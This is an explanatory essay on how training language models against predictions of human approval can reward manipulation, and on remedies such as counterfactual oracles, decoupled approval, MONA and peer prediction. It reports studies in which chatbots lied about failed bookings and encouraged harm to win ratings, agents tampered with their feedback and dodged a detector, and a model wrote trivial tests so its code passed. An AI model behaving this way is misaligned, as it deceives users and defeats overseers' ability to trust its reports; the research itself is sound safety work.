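In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model against a predictor of human decisions, then checked the predictor on new people. Participants decided whether a person or an AI system had written a short social media post. An explanation suggested what to look for, such as informal phrases or neatly balanced sentences, without giving the answer.

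The researchers first collected 21,263 decisions from 2,452 volunteers, who were right only 51.3% of the time. They used these decisions to train a simulator to predict how likely a reader is to answer "AI" after seeing a post and an explanation. On posts excluded from its training, the simulator had a log loss of 0.57, compared with 0.67 for a version that ignored the explanations. When volunteers' accuracy differed by at least 25 points between two explanations of the same post, the simulator identified the one that had led to higher accuracy 72% of the time.

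A language model then learned to write explanations that the simulator predicted would lead readers to the right answer. The reward therefore used the true origin of each post, unlike a reward for approval. But it depended just as heavily on predicting how people would respond, so it was open to the same selection effect.

In a randomised experiment, readers who saw the explanations were right an estimated 63.8% of the time, compared with 50.2% for readers who saw no explanation. The best alternative method reached 55.2%. In a similar experiment, people guessed the party of American politicians from their speeches, and were right 61.7% of the time with explanations and 50.7% without.

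Training on people's preferences helped much less. The researchers collected 18,891 choices between pairs of explanations and trained another model to write the kind that people preferred. Its explanations won 62% of comparisons with those from a commercial AI model without such training, but people who read the trained model's explanations were right only 54.3% of the time. The preferences contained little useful information. When a post was AI-written and only one of two explanations pointed towards AI, people preferred that one 50.8% of the time. But when one explanation was more than 50 words longer than the other, they preferred it 58.7% of the time.

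To check the simulator, Shu and colleagues compared its predictions with 11,774 new decisions by people who saw explanations from four trained models.

| What the explanation model learned from | Accuracy the simulator predicted | Accuracy of real readers |
|---|---|---|
| The simulator | 71.2% | 63.7% |
| A similar simulator, trained on an AI model's decisions | 55.1% | 55.1% |
| Whether its own answers were correct | 48.4% | 54.7% |
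| People's preferences between explanations | 51.4% | 54.3% |

The reported average error is 4.5 percentage points, with each model's results divided into human-written and AI-written posts. The model trained against the simulator had larger errors, at 6.3 points on human-written posts and 8.7 on AI-written ones, compared with an average of 3.5 for the other three models. The simulator substantially overestimated readers' accuracy only for explanations from the model trained against it, as expected from the selection effect.

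Most of the predicted benefit was still real. The simulator predicted a gain of about 21 points over readers who saw no explanation, and the actual gain was about 14. But the training was fairly gentle, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model, and stronger optimisation could widen the gap between predicted and actual gains. Averages over hundreds of decisions also don't show how well the simulator predicts the response to any one explanation. Without the new human decisions, the researchers would have had only the simulator's figure of 71%.

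## Can a predictor gain by changing the people it predicts?

An endorsement forecast can influence both evaluators who see it and people who don't. A news site might print, next to each claim, the share of readers a model expects to believe it. If the site moves claims with high figures to the top of the page, more people will read them and repeat them to friends. In both cases, the forecast helps cause the verdicts that later determine its score.

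Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace this problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible because people would act on any forecast they trusted. Perdomo and colleagues brought the idea into machine learning in 2020 under the name performative prediction, a framework in which the data a model faces depend on which model the developer deploys. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) connects this to Goodhart's law, the observation that people game a measure once something depends on it, but does not treat the two ideas as the same. A prediction can change people without anyone gaming it, as when the news site's readers change their minds.

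### Forecasts that come true because someone published them

Let *f*(*p*) be the share of people who endorse a claim after the site publishes the forecast *p*. A forecast is self-consistent, or a fixed point, if *f*(*p*) = *p*, meaning that it is still accurate after people react to it. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that such a forecast always exists if *f* is continuous. The graph of *f* then runs unbroken from the left side of a square to the right side, so it must meet the diagonal, where *f*(*p*) = *p*, at least once.

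There can be more than one self-consistent forecast. Suppose 20% of readers endorse a claim if the forecast is below one half, and 90% do if it is above. A model that published either 0.2 or 0.9 would then be calibrated for endorsement. But by the log loss formula given earlier, the expected loss is 0.50 for the forecast of 0.2 and 0.33 for the forecast of 0.9, because a crowd that splits 90 to 10 is easier to predict than one that splits 80 to 20. A scoring rule that is proper for fixed events therefore gives a better expected score to the forecast that makes people more predictable. The score doesn't depend on whether the claim is true, so for the brain claim, the forecast with the better score is the one that leads 90% of readers to believe a myth.

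Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways to reduce a model's loss. Learning means fitting people as they are, and steering means moving them to a state that is easier to predict. If the site currently publishes 0.2, a forecast of 0.9 has a loss of 1.86 on the verdicts already collected. The loss falls to 0.33 only after the site publishes 0.9 and readers change their minds, so the whole advantage of the higher forecast comes from steering.

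Sometimes no accurate forecast exists. If 90% of readers endorse the claim after seeing a low forecast and 20% after seeing a high one, every number the site could publish is wrong. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of a forecast of rising Covid-19 cases that leads governments to take measures that prevent it.

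Even a self-consistent forecast can be useless. If readers follow the site blindly, a forecast of any share *p* leads exactly that share to endorse the claim. The site could then publish 0.5 for every claim and be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing between claims. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) gives simple examples of such forecasts, which match the outcome probabilities exactly but explain none of the variation in outcomes.

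### Can a different scoring rule remove the incentive?

The problem remains even when only one forecast is self-consistent. Suppose 35% of readers endorse a claim if the forecast is 0, and endorsement rises by half a percentage point for each percentage point added to the forecast, so that *f*(*p*) = 0.35 + 0.5*p*. Only 0.70 is self-consistent, and its expected squared error is 0.21. A forecast of 1 leads 85% of readers to endorse the claim, so it is off by 15 percentage points, but its expected squared error is lower, at 0.15.

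*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves that every strictly proper scoring rule has cases like this. Under fairly mild assumptions about how people react, a forecast between 0 and 1 that gets the best score is almost never self-consistent. The more strongly people react, the larger the error can be. For a yes-or-no question and squared error, the best-scoring forecast is wrong by at most its distance from 0.5 multiplied by the largest number of points that a one-point change in the forecast can move people. In the example, the limit is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25 points. The paper also reports simulations of about 950 random reactions to forecasts with five possible outcomes, in which the average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the probabilities it produced was 0.10.

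For yes-or-no questions, a scoring rule can make this error as small as the designer likes, provided that people's reactions have a known maximum strength. But any such rule must make accuracy matter far more at some probabilities than at others. Oesterheld and colleagues compare it to paying a human forecaster millions of dollars for accuracy near 2/3 and a few cents for accuracy near 1/2. A model trained this way might be bad at predicting evenly divided crowds. If several forecasts are self-consistent, the rule still favours either the highest or the lowest. With three or more possible verdicts, such as "true", "false" and "unsure", no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

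These results apply to rules that compare a forecast with a single outcome. Boeken and colleagues avoid the problem by scoring an unbiased estimate of the gap between the forecast and the probability it produces. If the forecast is *p* and a share *q* of readers then endorse the claim, the expected squared error is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), and the second term rewards making people predictable. Using two readers' verdicts removes that term. If *y*₁ and *y*₂ are independent verdicts, each 1 for an endorsement and 0 otherwise, then the expected value of (*p* − *y*₁)(*p* − *y*₂) is (*p* − *q*)². Forecasts of 0.2 and 0.9 in the first example then both have an expected penalty of 0, so the score no longer favors 0.9, but it doesn't favor 0.2 either.

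Another approach is to ask for a separate forecast for each possible response. For Covid-19 cases, the forecaster gives one number for a world with social distancing and another for a world without it. These forecasts can stay correct whatever the government decides. But if the decision depends on them, they create a new incentive to misreport. Hudson (2024) explains this in *Joint Scoring Rules* with an example that also works for endorsement. An editor will publish whichever of two drafts has the higher predicted endorsement, and only the published draft counts towards the forecaster's score. Half of readers would endorse draft A and a quarter would endorse draft B. Honest forecasts lead the editor to publish A, with an expected log loss of 0.69. If the forecaster instead reports 0.2 for A, the editor publishes B and the expected loss falls to 0.56, because readers agree more about the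 worse draft.

Hudson's solution is to have two forecasters compete. Each one's score is its own accuracy minus its rival's, and the editor believes the more favourable forecast for each draft. Publishing a predictable draft then raises both forecasters' accuracy equally, so neither's score improves. A forecaster that is honest about A still outscores one that isn't. The proof assumes that both forecasters know the true probabilities.

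### When does training reward influence?

These incentives matter only if training lets a forecast affect its own label. In ordinary supervised training, a forecast can't do this because the trainer collects and stores the verdicts before adjusting the model to fit them.

Retraining on new verdicts after each release doesn't reward influence either, although it lets past forecasts affect the data. If readers respond as in the first example, a starting forecast of 0.4 leads 20% of them to endorse the claim. The retrained model then reports 0.2, and the forecast stays there. If the site starts at 0.6, it ends up at 0.9. The starting forecast, rather than the score, determines the result. With contrary readers, the forecast would swing between 0.2 and 0.9 forever. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner present a theorem that rules out such swings for certain well-behaved loss functions if the data respond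 weakly enough to the model.

A predictor can gain by influencing people when a developer compares whole models by their results after release. Suppose a company shows one group of readers a model that reports 0.2 and another group a model that reports 0.9, then keeps the model with the lower loss. It will keep the second, even though nobody trained either model to influence readers. Hudson lists this kind of selection as one of four routes to the problem. A model might also search for the forecast with the best expected score, or learn from historical data to seek good scores and later be able to influence events. Finally, developers might build powerful models by some method other than gradient-based training.

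Hudson tested the incentive in an artificial world with eight actions and eight outcomes, using a training signal that deliberately included the forecasts' effect on a decision-maker's choice. Models became very accurate about the chosen action but less accurate across all eight, because they steered the decision-maker towards predictable actions. The decision-maker's results also stopped improving sooner than with competing forecasters. Removing the forecasts' effect on the choice from the training signal reduced steering in models that had already learned it, and competition between two different forecasts reduced it faster and further. So models can learn to steer people when training rewards it, but the experiment can't show how often ordinary training rewards steering, because Hudson built the reward in.

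### Training on users' reactions

A chatbot trained on its users' ratings can influence its score much more, because users read its messages before they rate them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. In each round, the chatbot talked to simulated users, another AI model supplied their ratings, and the researchers trained the chatbot to favour the kinds of messages that got the best ratings.

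Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. When a booking tool failed, the chatbot learned to tell users that it had booked their trip, since they couldn't see the error. It also learned to encourage drug use and violence among users who wanted encouragement. In another setting, users were undecided about trying something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it had a good experience and gave higher ratings later in the conversation. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks, which made users much more likely to go ahead. It got higher ratings here by changing what people did, although the researchers acknowledge that this set-up was unrealistic.

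The chatbot could also target a small minority. In one version, only 2% of the users who came for therapy-like conversations rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise them from background details and behaved well with everyone else. Even if the model misbehaved with every user in that 2%, a reviewer who read 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing only good behaviour.

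Attempts to prevent the problem had mixed results. Williams and colleagues added standard safety examples until they made up as much as 75% of the training data. This barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety tests. They also had another AI model remove harmful conversations from the training data. The chatbot then stopped lying about bookings but started to talk users out of their trips instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such bad weather.

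El and Zou (2025) later found similar effects in *Moloch's Bargain*, when they trained models to win over simulated audiences in markets, elections and social media. A 6.3% rise in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation. On social media, engagement rose by 7.5% and disinformation by 188.6%. This happened even though El and Zou had explicitly told the models to be truthful.

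Both studies used simulated people, but companies have also trained models on real users' reactions. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model at Meta that predicts whether a user will respond to a message with a heart emoji, which happens to about 1 message in 1,000. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the actual rate of hearts. The researchers then trained chatbots on this score alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety, and tested them on the public. The version that gave the score the most weight received 28% more hearts than a version trained without it.

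The chatbot's most visible change was a more positive and bubbly tone. Its helpfulness and safety scores fell, and the researchers found that too much optimisation led to repetitive endings such as "Bye! Sending Love!" A farewell like that might prompt a user to send a heart without making the conversation more useful. The experiment measured reactions, so it doesn't show whether the chatbot changed what people believed or wanted.

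*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of improving chatbots in public use, concludes that predictions of user reactions such as a thumbs-up are unsuitable as a direct training reward. Users tended to click thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common, and often left early clarifying questions unrated. A model trained on these clicks therefore favoured flattery and long answers. After a failed experiment, the developers used the predictions only as one of several scores for ranking candidate responses, which still selects for predicted endorsement, but less strongly.

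### Hiding the forecast from evaluators

The simplest remedy is blind labelling, collecting verdicts from people who haven't seen the forecast. The forecast can't influence these verdicts, so ordinary proper scoring rules work again. If 35% of these people endorse a claim, the best forecast is 0.35, and the model can't improve its score by making anyone more predictable.

The drawback is that the forecast may be wrong about everyone who reads it. In the first example, only 20% of the readers who see the 0.35 forecast endorse the claim, because the forecast is below one half. The site could make this clear by labelling the figure as the share of people who would believe the claim without seeing a forecast. It also has to keep some people from seeing the figure or hearing about it from others, which gets harder as the site becomes more popular. And a model's earlier forecasts may already have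 changed what these people think.

Blind labelling doesn't work when people rate the model's own messages. A developer can hide the model's prediction that a user will like some advice, but the user has to read the advice to rate it.

### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, extend the idea from hiding a forecast from evaluators to hiding it from the whole world. An oracle, in this sense, is an AI system that can only answer questions. Their counterfactual oracle works as follows:

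1. The oracle gives its answer, and a random process decides whether to hide it. The chance of hiding it is small.
2. If the process hides the answer, nobody ever reads it. An automatic system waits for the real outcome and scores the answer with a proper scoring rule.
3. Otherwise, the oracle receives a reward of zero and shuts down, and only then do people read the answer.

The oracle is rewarded only when nobody reads its answer, so it gains nothing by manipulating readers and does best by forecasting what would happen if nobody read the answer. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) makes the same point with a diagram in which nothing that happens in the real world after people read the answer can affect the reward.

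Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way to predict the profits of 26 invented companies. When people saw a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the prediction. If a company would earn 6 when nobody saw the forecast, the trained network predicts 6, but publishing that prediction raises the profit to 7.8. A forecast of 10.5 would come true if published. The network's error fell to zero for predictions that nobody saw, but not for those that people saw.

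This is a serious drawback for someone who needs to know what will happen after publication, but an advantage for warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want forecasts that prevent themselves from coming true. A counterfactual oracle is not penalized when people read its warning and avert the disaster.

The method also wastes data. If the process hides 1 answer in 100, the oracle learns nothing from the other 99. The automatic system must also be able to score the hidden answers, so asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if someone tests the treatment even when the answer is hidden. People also mustn't ask a second oracle the same question when the first oracle's answer is hidden, because the first oracle would then be predicting a world in which people had read the second one's answer.

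*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes a variation in which the hiding happens only in an imagined world that the system uses for planning.

### Judging a different action from the one taken

Decoupled approval is designed for systems whose actions can interfere with their own feedback. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) developed it from Christiano's approval-directed agents. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from the same set of probabilities. It carries out one and asks its supervisor to rate the other. The rating affects only how likely the agent is to choose the rated action.

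For example, a robot might be able to either tidy a room or press a button that adds 10 to the next rating the computer records. Its supervisor rates tidying 1 and pressing the button 0. With ordinary training, the recorded ratings are 1 for tidying and 10 for pressing the button, so the robot learns to press the button. With decoupled approval, the extra 10 points go to whichever action the robot happens to ask about. If it presses the button half the time, each action's rating rises by 5 on average. Tidying then gets 6 and pressing the button gets 5, so the robot learns to tidy.

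Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world where agents collected apples. The distance between two blocks stored the feedback, so an agent could change the feedback by pushing the blocks. The table shows the results for four agents.

| How the agent learned | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval of the action it took | 18% | 13.4 |
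| Approval of an independently drawn action | 6% | 13.7 |
| Feedback it could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from replacing long-term reward with approval of single actions. Decoupling then reduced tampering to the level of an agent that had nothing to gain from it. Punishing tampering directly was much less effective. An agent trained with a tampering detector tampered in 84% of episodes. It learned to move the blocks a little at a time, which often escaped detection.

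The mathematical guarantee holds only if tampering raises or lowers every rating by the same amount. A joke that puts a user in a good mood might do this. But if flattery makes a user fonder of flattery, it changes some ratings more than others, and the guarantee no longer applies. The supervisor also has to judge the long-term value of actions that the agent may never take. In the experiment, a neural network trained on the true rewards made these judgments, and a person might make them much less accurately.

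### Rewarding each step before its consequences

A chatbot that encourages someone to smoke so as to earn better ratings later needs at least two steps, one to change the person and another to collect the reward. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, break the link between them. MONA stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains each action on its immediate reward plus the rewards that follow. MONA replaces the later rewards with an overseer's opinion of how useful the action will be:

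training signal = immediate reward + overseer's approval.

The agent can still learn long plans, but only through steps that seem sensible to the overseer in advance. Farquhar and colleagues prove that such an agent, when choosing an action, has no incentive to control later situations or rewards.

Three experiments compared MONA with ordinary training. In one, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. An AI rater checked whether the tests were correct, but the reward for the program depended only on passing the model's own tests. With ordinary training, the model learned to write trivial tests, such as one with an empty list as the input and zero as the answer, and then a program that always returned zero. With MONA, the model earned less of the measured reward but did better on a separate set of good tests.

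In another experiment, a model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. The researchers had made nationality a perfect guide to the right decision. The ordinarily trained model learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary. It described an English applicant's finances more negatively than those of an otherwise identical Welsh applicant, and its decisions were more accurate than they could have been without this information. The model trained with MONA was about as accurate as it could be without using nationality.

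In the third experiment, an agent in a simple grid was supposed to push one block into a hole. With a long planning horizon, it blocked the camera that would have ended the task and pushed in two blocks, whereas with MONA it pushed in only one.

MONA's success depends on what the overseer approves of. In the interview *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, Lindner, one of the MONA researchers, says the AI rater in the programming experiment probably scored thorough tests higher, although its instructions mentioned only correctness. If it had scored trivial tests just as high, MONA would not have discouraged them. Lindner expects human overseers to disapprove of the early steps of a manipulative plan in a similar way, because those steps tend to look odd.

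The overseer must also judge the step without seeing its results. In a variation of the loan experiment, a fixed copy of the model made the decision, and the copy's success served as the approval for the summary. The model went back to hiding nationality in the summary's tone because this helped the copy decide correctly.

Like approval-directed agents, MONA misses good plans that the overseer can't appreciate. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that top players first took for a blunder and later considered brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would probably never learn such a move. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend the method for 2025 systems, because the risks it addresses were still limited.

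MONA also doesn't prevent manipulation within a single step. A flattering answer can win approval immediately, so the method doesn't remove sycophancy. Filan raises a related objection from the AI researcher Richard Ngo. Suppose an AI system is writing a book and its overseer reads the first paragraph. The overseer judges the paragraph by imagining the finished book, and thinks the book will sell well without realising that it would be propaganda for AI. The paragraph earns approval at once, so ignoring later rewards doesn't help.

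## How can a model be trained to report truth, and where does that fail?

Decoupled approval and MONA make manipulation less rewarding, but they still train a model on somebody's opinion. A trainer who wants a model to report *t* needs information about the truth. The trainer can look up the answer to some questions, and for others can try to infer it from the pattern of people's verdicts or build a model that treats those verdicts as evidence.

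### Scoring confidence against an answer key

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues showed language models a proposed answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability the model gave to "true" as its confidence. Later training can make these estimates less accurate. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that reinforcement learning tends to make models overconfident even if they start out well calibrated. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a model loses nothing by guessing and sounding sure.

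Their alternative, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, has the model state a confidence *q* with each answer. If *c* is 1 when the answer matches the key and 0 when it doesn't, then

reward = *c* − (*q* − *c*)².

For an answer with a chance *p* of being right, the expected reward works out as

*p*² − (*q* − *p*)².

The model scores highest on average when it chooses the answer with the highest probability *p* of being right and gives a confidence *q* equal to *p*. An answer with a 60% chance of being right scores 0.36 on average if the model gives 60% as its confidence, and 0.20 if it gives 100%.

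Log loss is a proper scoring rule, but it wouldn't work here. An answer with a 50% chance of being right would score −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero would score 0. Training would therefore favor the deliberately wrong answer over any answer with less than about a 65% chance of being right.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each of which requires facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of these paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. The table compares its accuracy and calibration error on HotpotQA with the averages on six other datasets.

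| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: calibration error | Other datasets: accuracy | Other datasets: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| The same, plus a separate model to predict confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Reward for correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

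The new reward nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA with almost no loss of accuracy. When the model trained only for correctness was instead prompted to reason about its uncertainty, its calibration error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34.

But the trained model's stated confidence still didn't separate its right answers from its wrong ones very well. A model with the same accuracy that always stated 62% confidence would also be calibrated, and its squared error would be about 0.24, compared with 0.21 for the trained model.

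### Confidence in single claims

A long answer can contain three true claims and one false one, so a reader can't tell from a single confidence score which claim to doubt. Abbasli, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models*, split answers into claims of at most 15 words, gave each claim a confidence score, and recalibrated the scores on held-out data. With GPT-4o, an older model, the calibration error was 0.006 on the trivia questions in TriviaQA but 0.412 on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions.

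GPT-4o stated false claims fluently and confidently, and the method passed that confidence on. Having a model cross-examine the answers for contradictions reduced the error on TruthfulQA to 0.112. The claim-level method didn't fail with every model, and its error on TruthfulQA was only 0.066 with the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. But *e* and *t* differ most on misconceptions, so a low error on trivia is weak evidence that a model's confidence follows truth rather than popularity.

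*Truth in Contrast* (Srey, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) estimates whether a claim is true from the probability the model assigns to its wording, without asking the model for an opinion. It measures this probability once after text introducing a factual statement and once after text introducing a non-factual one. Subtracting the second log probability from the first and adding the prior log-odds gives the log-odds that the claim is true. The subtraction helps offset influences such as rare words, which make a claim less probable after either introduction. On about 48,700 statements in eight languages, the average calibration error was 0.115, compared with 0.339 for the method of Kadavath and colleagues.

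The results for Hindi show why calibration isn't enough. The calibration error was only 0.06 in Hindi, lower than the 0.16 in English, but a random true claim scored above a random false one just 58% of the time, compared with 78% in English. The squared error in Hindi was 0.248, almost the same as the 0.25 from answering 50% to everything.

### Does calibration carry over to questions nobody can check?

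If a model learns to read its own internal signs of uncertainty, those signs might be as informative about a research plan as about a trivia question. Damani and colleagues suggest that when one model gives both the answer and the confidence, it can base the confidence on whatever it used to produce the answer.

The results support only part of this hope. Training on HotpotQA halved the calibration error on other datasets compared with ordinary training, but the error was still seven times as large as on HotpotQA. For some questions, the model's confidences in contradictory answers added up to more than 100%. All of the other datasets had answer keys, so the experiment tested whether calibration carries over to new subjects, but not to questions whose answers can't be checked.

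That move could be harder. In the HotpotQA experiment, a missing paragraph was a useful warning sign, but a question about whether an essay's argument is sound may offer no such clue. People have also usually had the chance to correct popular mistakes about checkable questions. When nobody can check, a mistake can remain in thousands of documents, and a model may be confident in it because it appeared so often in the training data.

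A trainer can get closer to rewarding truth by using questions whose answers will become known later. A model could state its confidence today that a psychology experiment will replicate, and the trainer could score it next year. This would test calibration on questions that nobody can answer yet, but not on questions that nobody will ever answer.

### Estimating each evaluator's errors

A trainer without an answer key may still have several people's verdicts on each claim. In 1979, the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method for estimating individual error rates when the right answers are unknown, using medical records as their example. Applied to claims, their model gives each evaluator *j* a chance *a*ⱼ of endorsing a true claim and *b*ⱼ of endorsing a false one. It assumes that evaluators' errors are independent once the truth of a claim is fixed.

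With known error rates, combining verdicts is simple. Each endorsement multiplies the odds that the claim is true by *a*ⱼ/*b*ⱼ, and each rejection multiplies them by (1 − *a*ⱼ)/(1 − *b*ⱼ). Suppose a careful evaluator (*a* = 0.95, *b* = 0.05) rejects a claim and two careless ones (*a* = 0.6, *b* = 0.4) endorse it. Starting from even odds, the result is

(0.05/0.95) × (0.6/0.4)² ≈ 0.12,

which is a probability of about 0.11. The claim is probably false, although most of the evaluators endorsed it.

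The method finds the error rates by starting with a guess at the truth, such as the majority verdict on each claim. It estimates each evaluator's error rates as if that guess were right, uses those rates to recalculate the probability that each claim is true, and repeats the two steps until the estimates stop changing. Evaluators who often disagree with the emerging consensus lose influence.

This method fails when evaluators share errors. Suppose two of three evaluators copy their verdicts from the same unreliable website. Because they always agree, the method can fit the data by treating those two as perfect and the independent evaluator as error-prone. It then reports the website's opinion as the truth. Even when errors are independent, any method that uses only votes requires some outside reason to trust the evaluators.

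### How predictions can overturn a wrong majority

In 2017, Prelec, Seung and McCoy proposed asking people for their own answer and a prediction of how others will answer. The "surprisingly popular" answer is the one that more people give than the group predicted. *Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) works through the standard example, whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but Philadelphia is much better known.

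Suppose 80% of people answer yes and predict that 95% of others will too. The other 20% know that the answer is no, but expect 80% of people to get it wrong. The average prediction for yes is

0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.92.

"Yes" gets 80% of the votes and "no" gets 20%. "No" was predicted to get only 8%, so the rule selects it over the majority answer.

We can compare the endorsement probability of 0.80 with the predictions. Suppose 97% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and 80% say yes when it isn't. Someone who isn't sure whether it is the capital should predict a figure between the two. The average prediction will then be higher than the share who actually say yes if the claim is false, and lower if it is true.

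The argument holds only if people are more likely to endorse a claim when it is true than when it is false. The persuasive headlines described earlier don't meet this condition, because 80% of readers believed the false ones and 50% believed the true ones. If readers predicted that between 50% and 80% of readers would believe each headline, the rule would get every headline wrong.

The rule also works only if people predict others' answers sensibly. If those who wrongly answered "yes" had predicted 70% agreement instead of 95%, the average prediction would have been 72%, and the rule would have selected "yes". The rule can also fail if nobody knows the answer, or if the people who know it assume everyone else does too.

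### Rewarding honest answers

The surprisingly popular rule assumes that people answer honestly. Prelec had already proposed a way to encourage this in 2004, the Bayesian truth serum. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, give the score for a person who gives answer *k* as

log(*x*ₖ / *y*ₖ) + Σᵢ *x*ᵢ log(*p*ᵢ / *x*ᵢ).

Here *x*ᵢ is the share of people who give answer *i*, *y*ₖ is the geometric mean of the group's predictions for answer *k*, and *p*ᵢ is this person's prediction for answer *i*. The first term rewards answers that are more common than the group predicted. The second is highest when the person predicts the shares exactly.

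In the Philadelphia example, people who answer no score about 1.11 and people who answer yes score about −0.28. People who believe the wrong answer can't foresee this, because they take their own belief as a sign that the belief is common and so expect others to underestimate how common it is. Both groups therefore expect to score best by answering honestly.

The proof assumes a large group whose members start with the same beliefs about how opinions might be distributed, receive independent information, and update their beliefs by the rules of probability. It also assumes that different opinions lead to different predictions. Under these conditions, each person does best by answering honestly if everyone else does. But the guarantee concerns what people believe, so a group that believes a myth will honestly report it.

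### Crowds of language models

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues replaced the people with language models, which can answer thousands of questions overnight. They collected 125 votes per question from five open models and combined them in five ways, including majority voting and the surprisingly popular rule. No method consistently beat a single answer. On 100 questions about events after the models' training, every method did about as well as chance.

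The surprisingly popular rule had no stable relationship with the truth. On 35 expert-level questions, choosing the opposite of its answer was right 80% of the time. This is weak evidence because the sample is tiny and the paper's appendix describes the same questions as a success for the rule. There is firmer evidence that the models predicted one another's votes much better than they predicted which answers were right. They had learned something about what other models, rather than people, would endorse.

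The main problem is that models make the same mistakes. They even gave correlated answers when the researchers showed them random characters and told them to pick A, B, C or D. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. A developer needs an answer key to find out which model is best, but the vote still lost a lot of knowledge, since at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

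Voting can work when the voters' errors are less alike. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), several models judged 12 candidate answers from another model. On one reasoning benchmark, the jury chose correctly 56.7% of the time, while the most common answer among the candidates was correct 36.7% of the time. The paper attributes the difference to the weaker correlation between different models' errors. A developer who wants to rely on a jury for uncheckable questions would have to know that its members' errors still differ on those questions, which can't be measured without known answers.

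Scoring that rewards honesty doesn't remove mistakes the models share. *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?* had four language models judge 871 code-review items. Every version of Bayesian truth serum was about one percentage point less accurate than a simple majority vote, although the serum's confidence was better calibrated.

### Peer prediction as a training reward

The Bayesian truth serum belongs to a family of methods called peer prediction, which score each answer by comparing it with other people's reports instead of with a key. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply another member of the family to language models. A small "expert" model predicts one participant's answer, first without help and then after reading another participant's answer. The second participant's score is the improvement:

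log P(target's answer, given source's answer) − log P(target's answer).

If reading the source's answer raises the expert's probability for the target's answer from 0.2 to 0.5, the source scores log 2.5, or about 0.92. If it lowers the probability to 0.1, the source scores about -0.69. The expert only has to judge whether one answer helps predict another, not which answer is right.

The researchers first damaged an 8-billion-parameter model by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers, then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores over answers with low ones. The second step recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert was about 60 times smaller than the model. Training on the direct judgments of a much larger model worked less well. In evaluation, peer prediction also got better at detecting deception as the size gap between expert and participants grew.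 By contrast, direct judging did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times the judge's size.

The participants were four copies of the same model, only one of which had instructions to deceive. A false answer does not predict well what three honest copies will say. But if most of the copies shared a misconception, repeating it would predict their answers well and could earn a high score. Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium with the highest expected payoff when everyone shares the same prior beliefs, and approximately an equilibrium in a large, diverse group with different beliefs. They leave collusion between participants as an open problem.

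Mytsyk and colleagues used the Bayesian truth serum to reduce sycophancy. They gave a 3-billion-parameter model a true-or-false question along with a user's opinion, and sampled 64 responses. Each response included an answer and a prediction of how many people would answer "true". The researchers scored the responses as if 64 people had given them, and trained the model on the scores.

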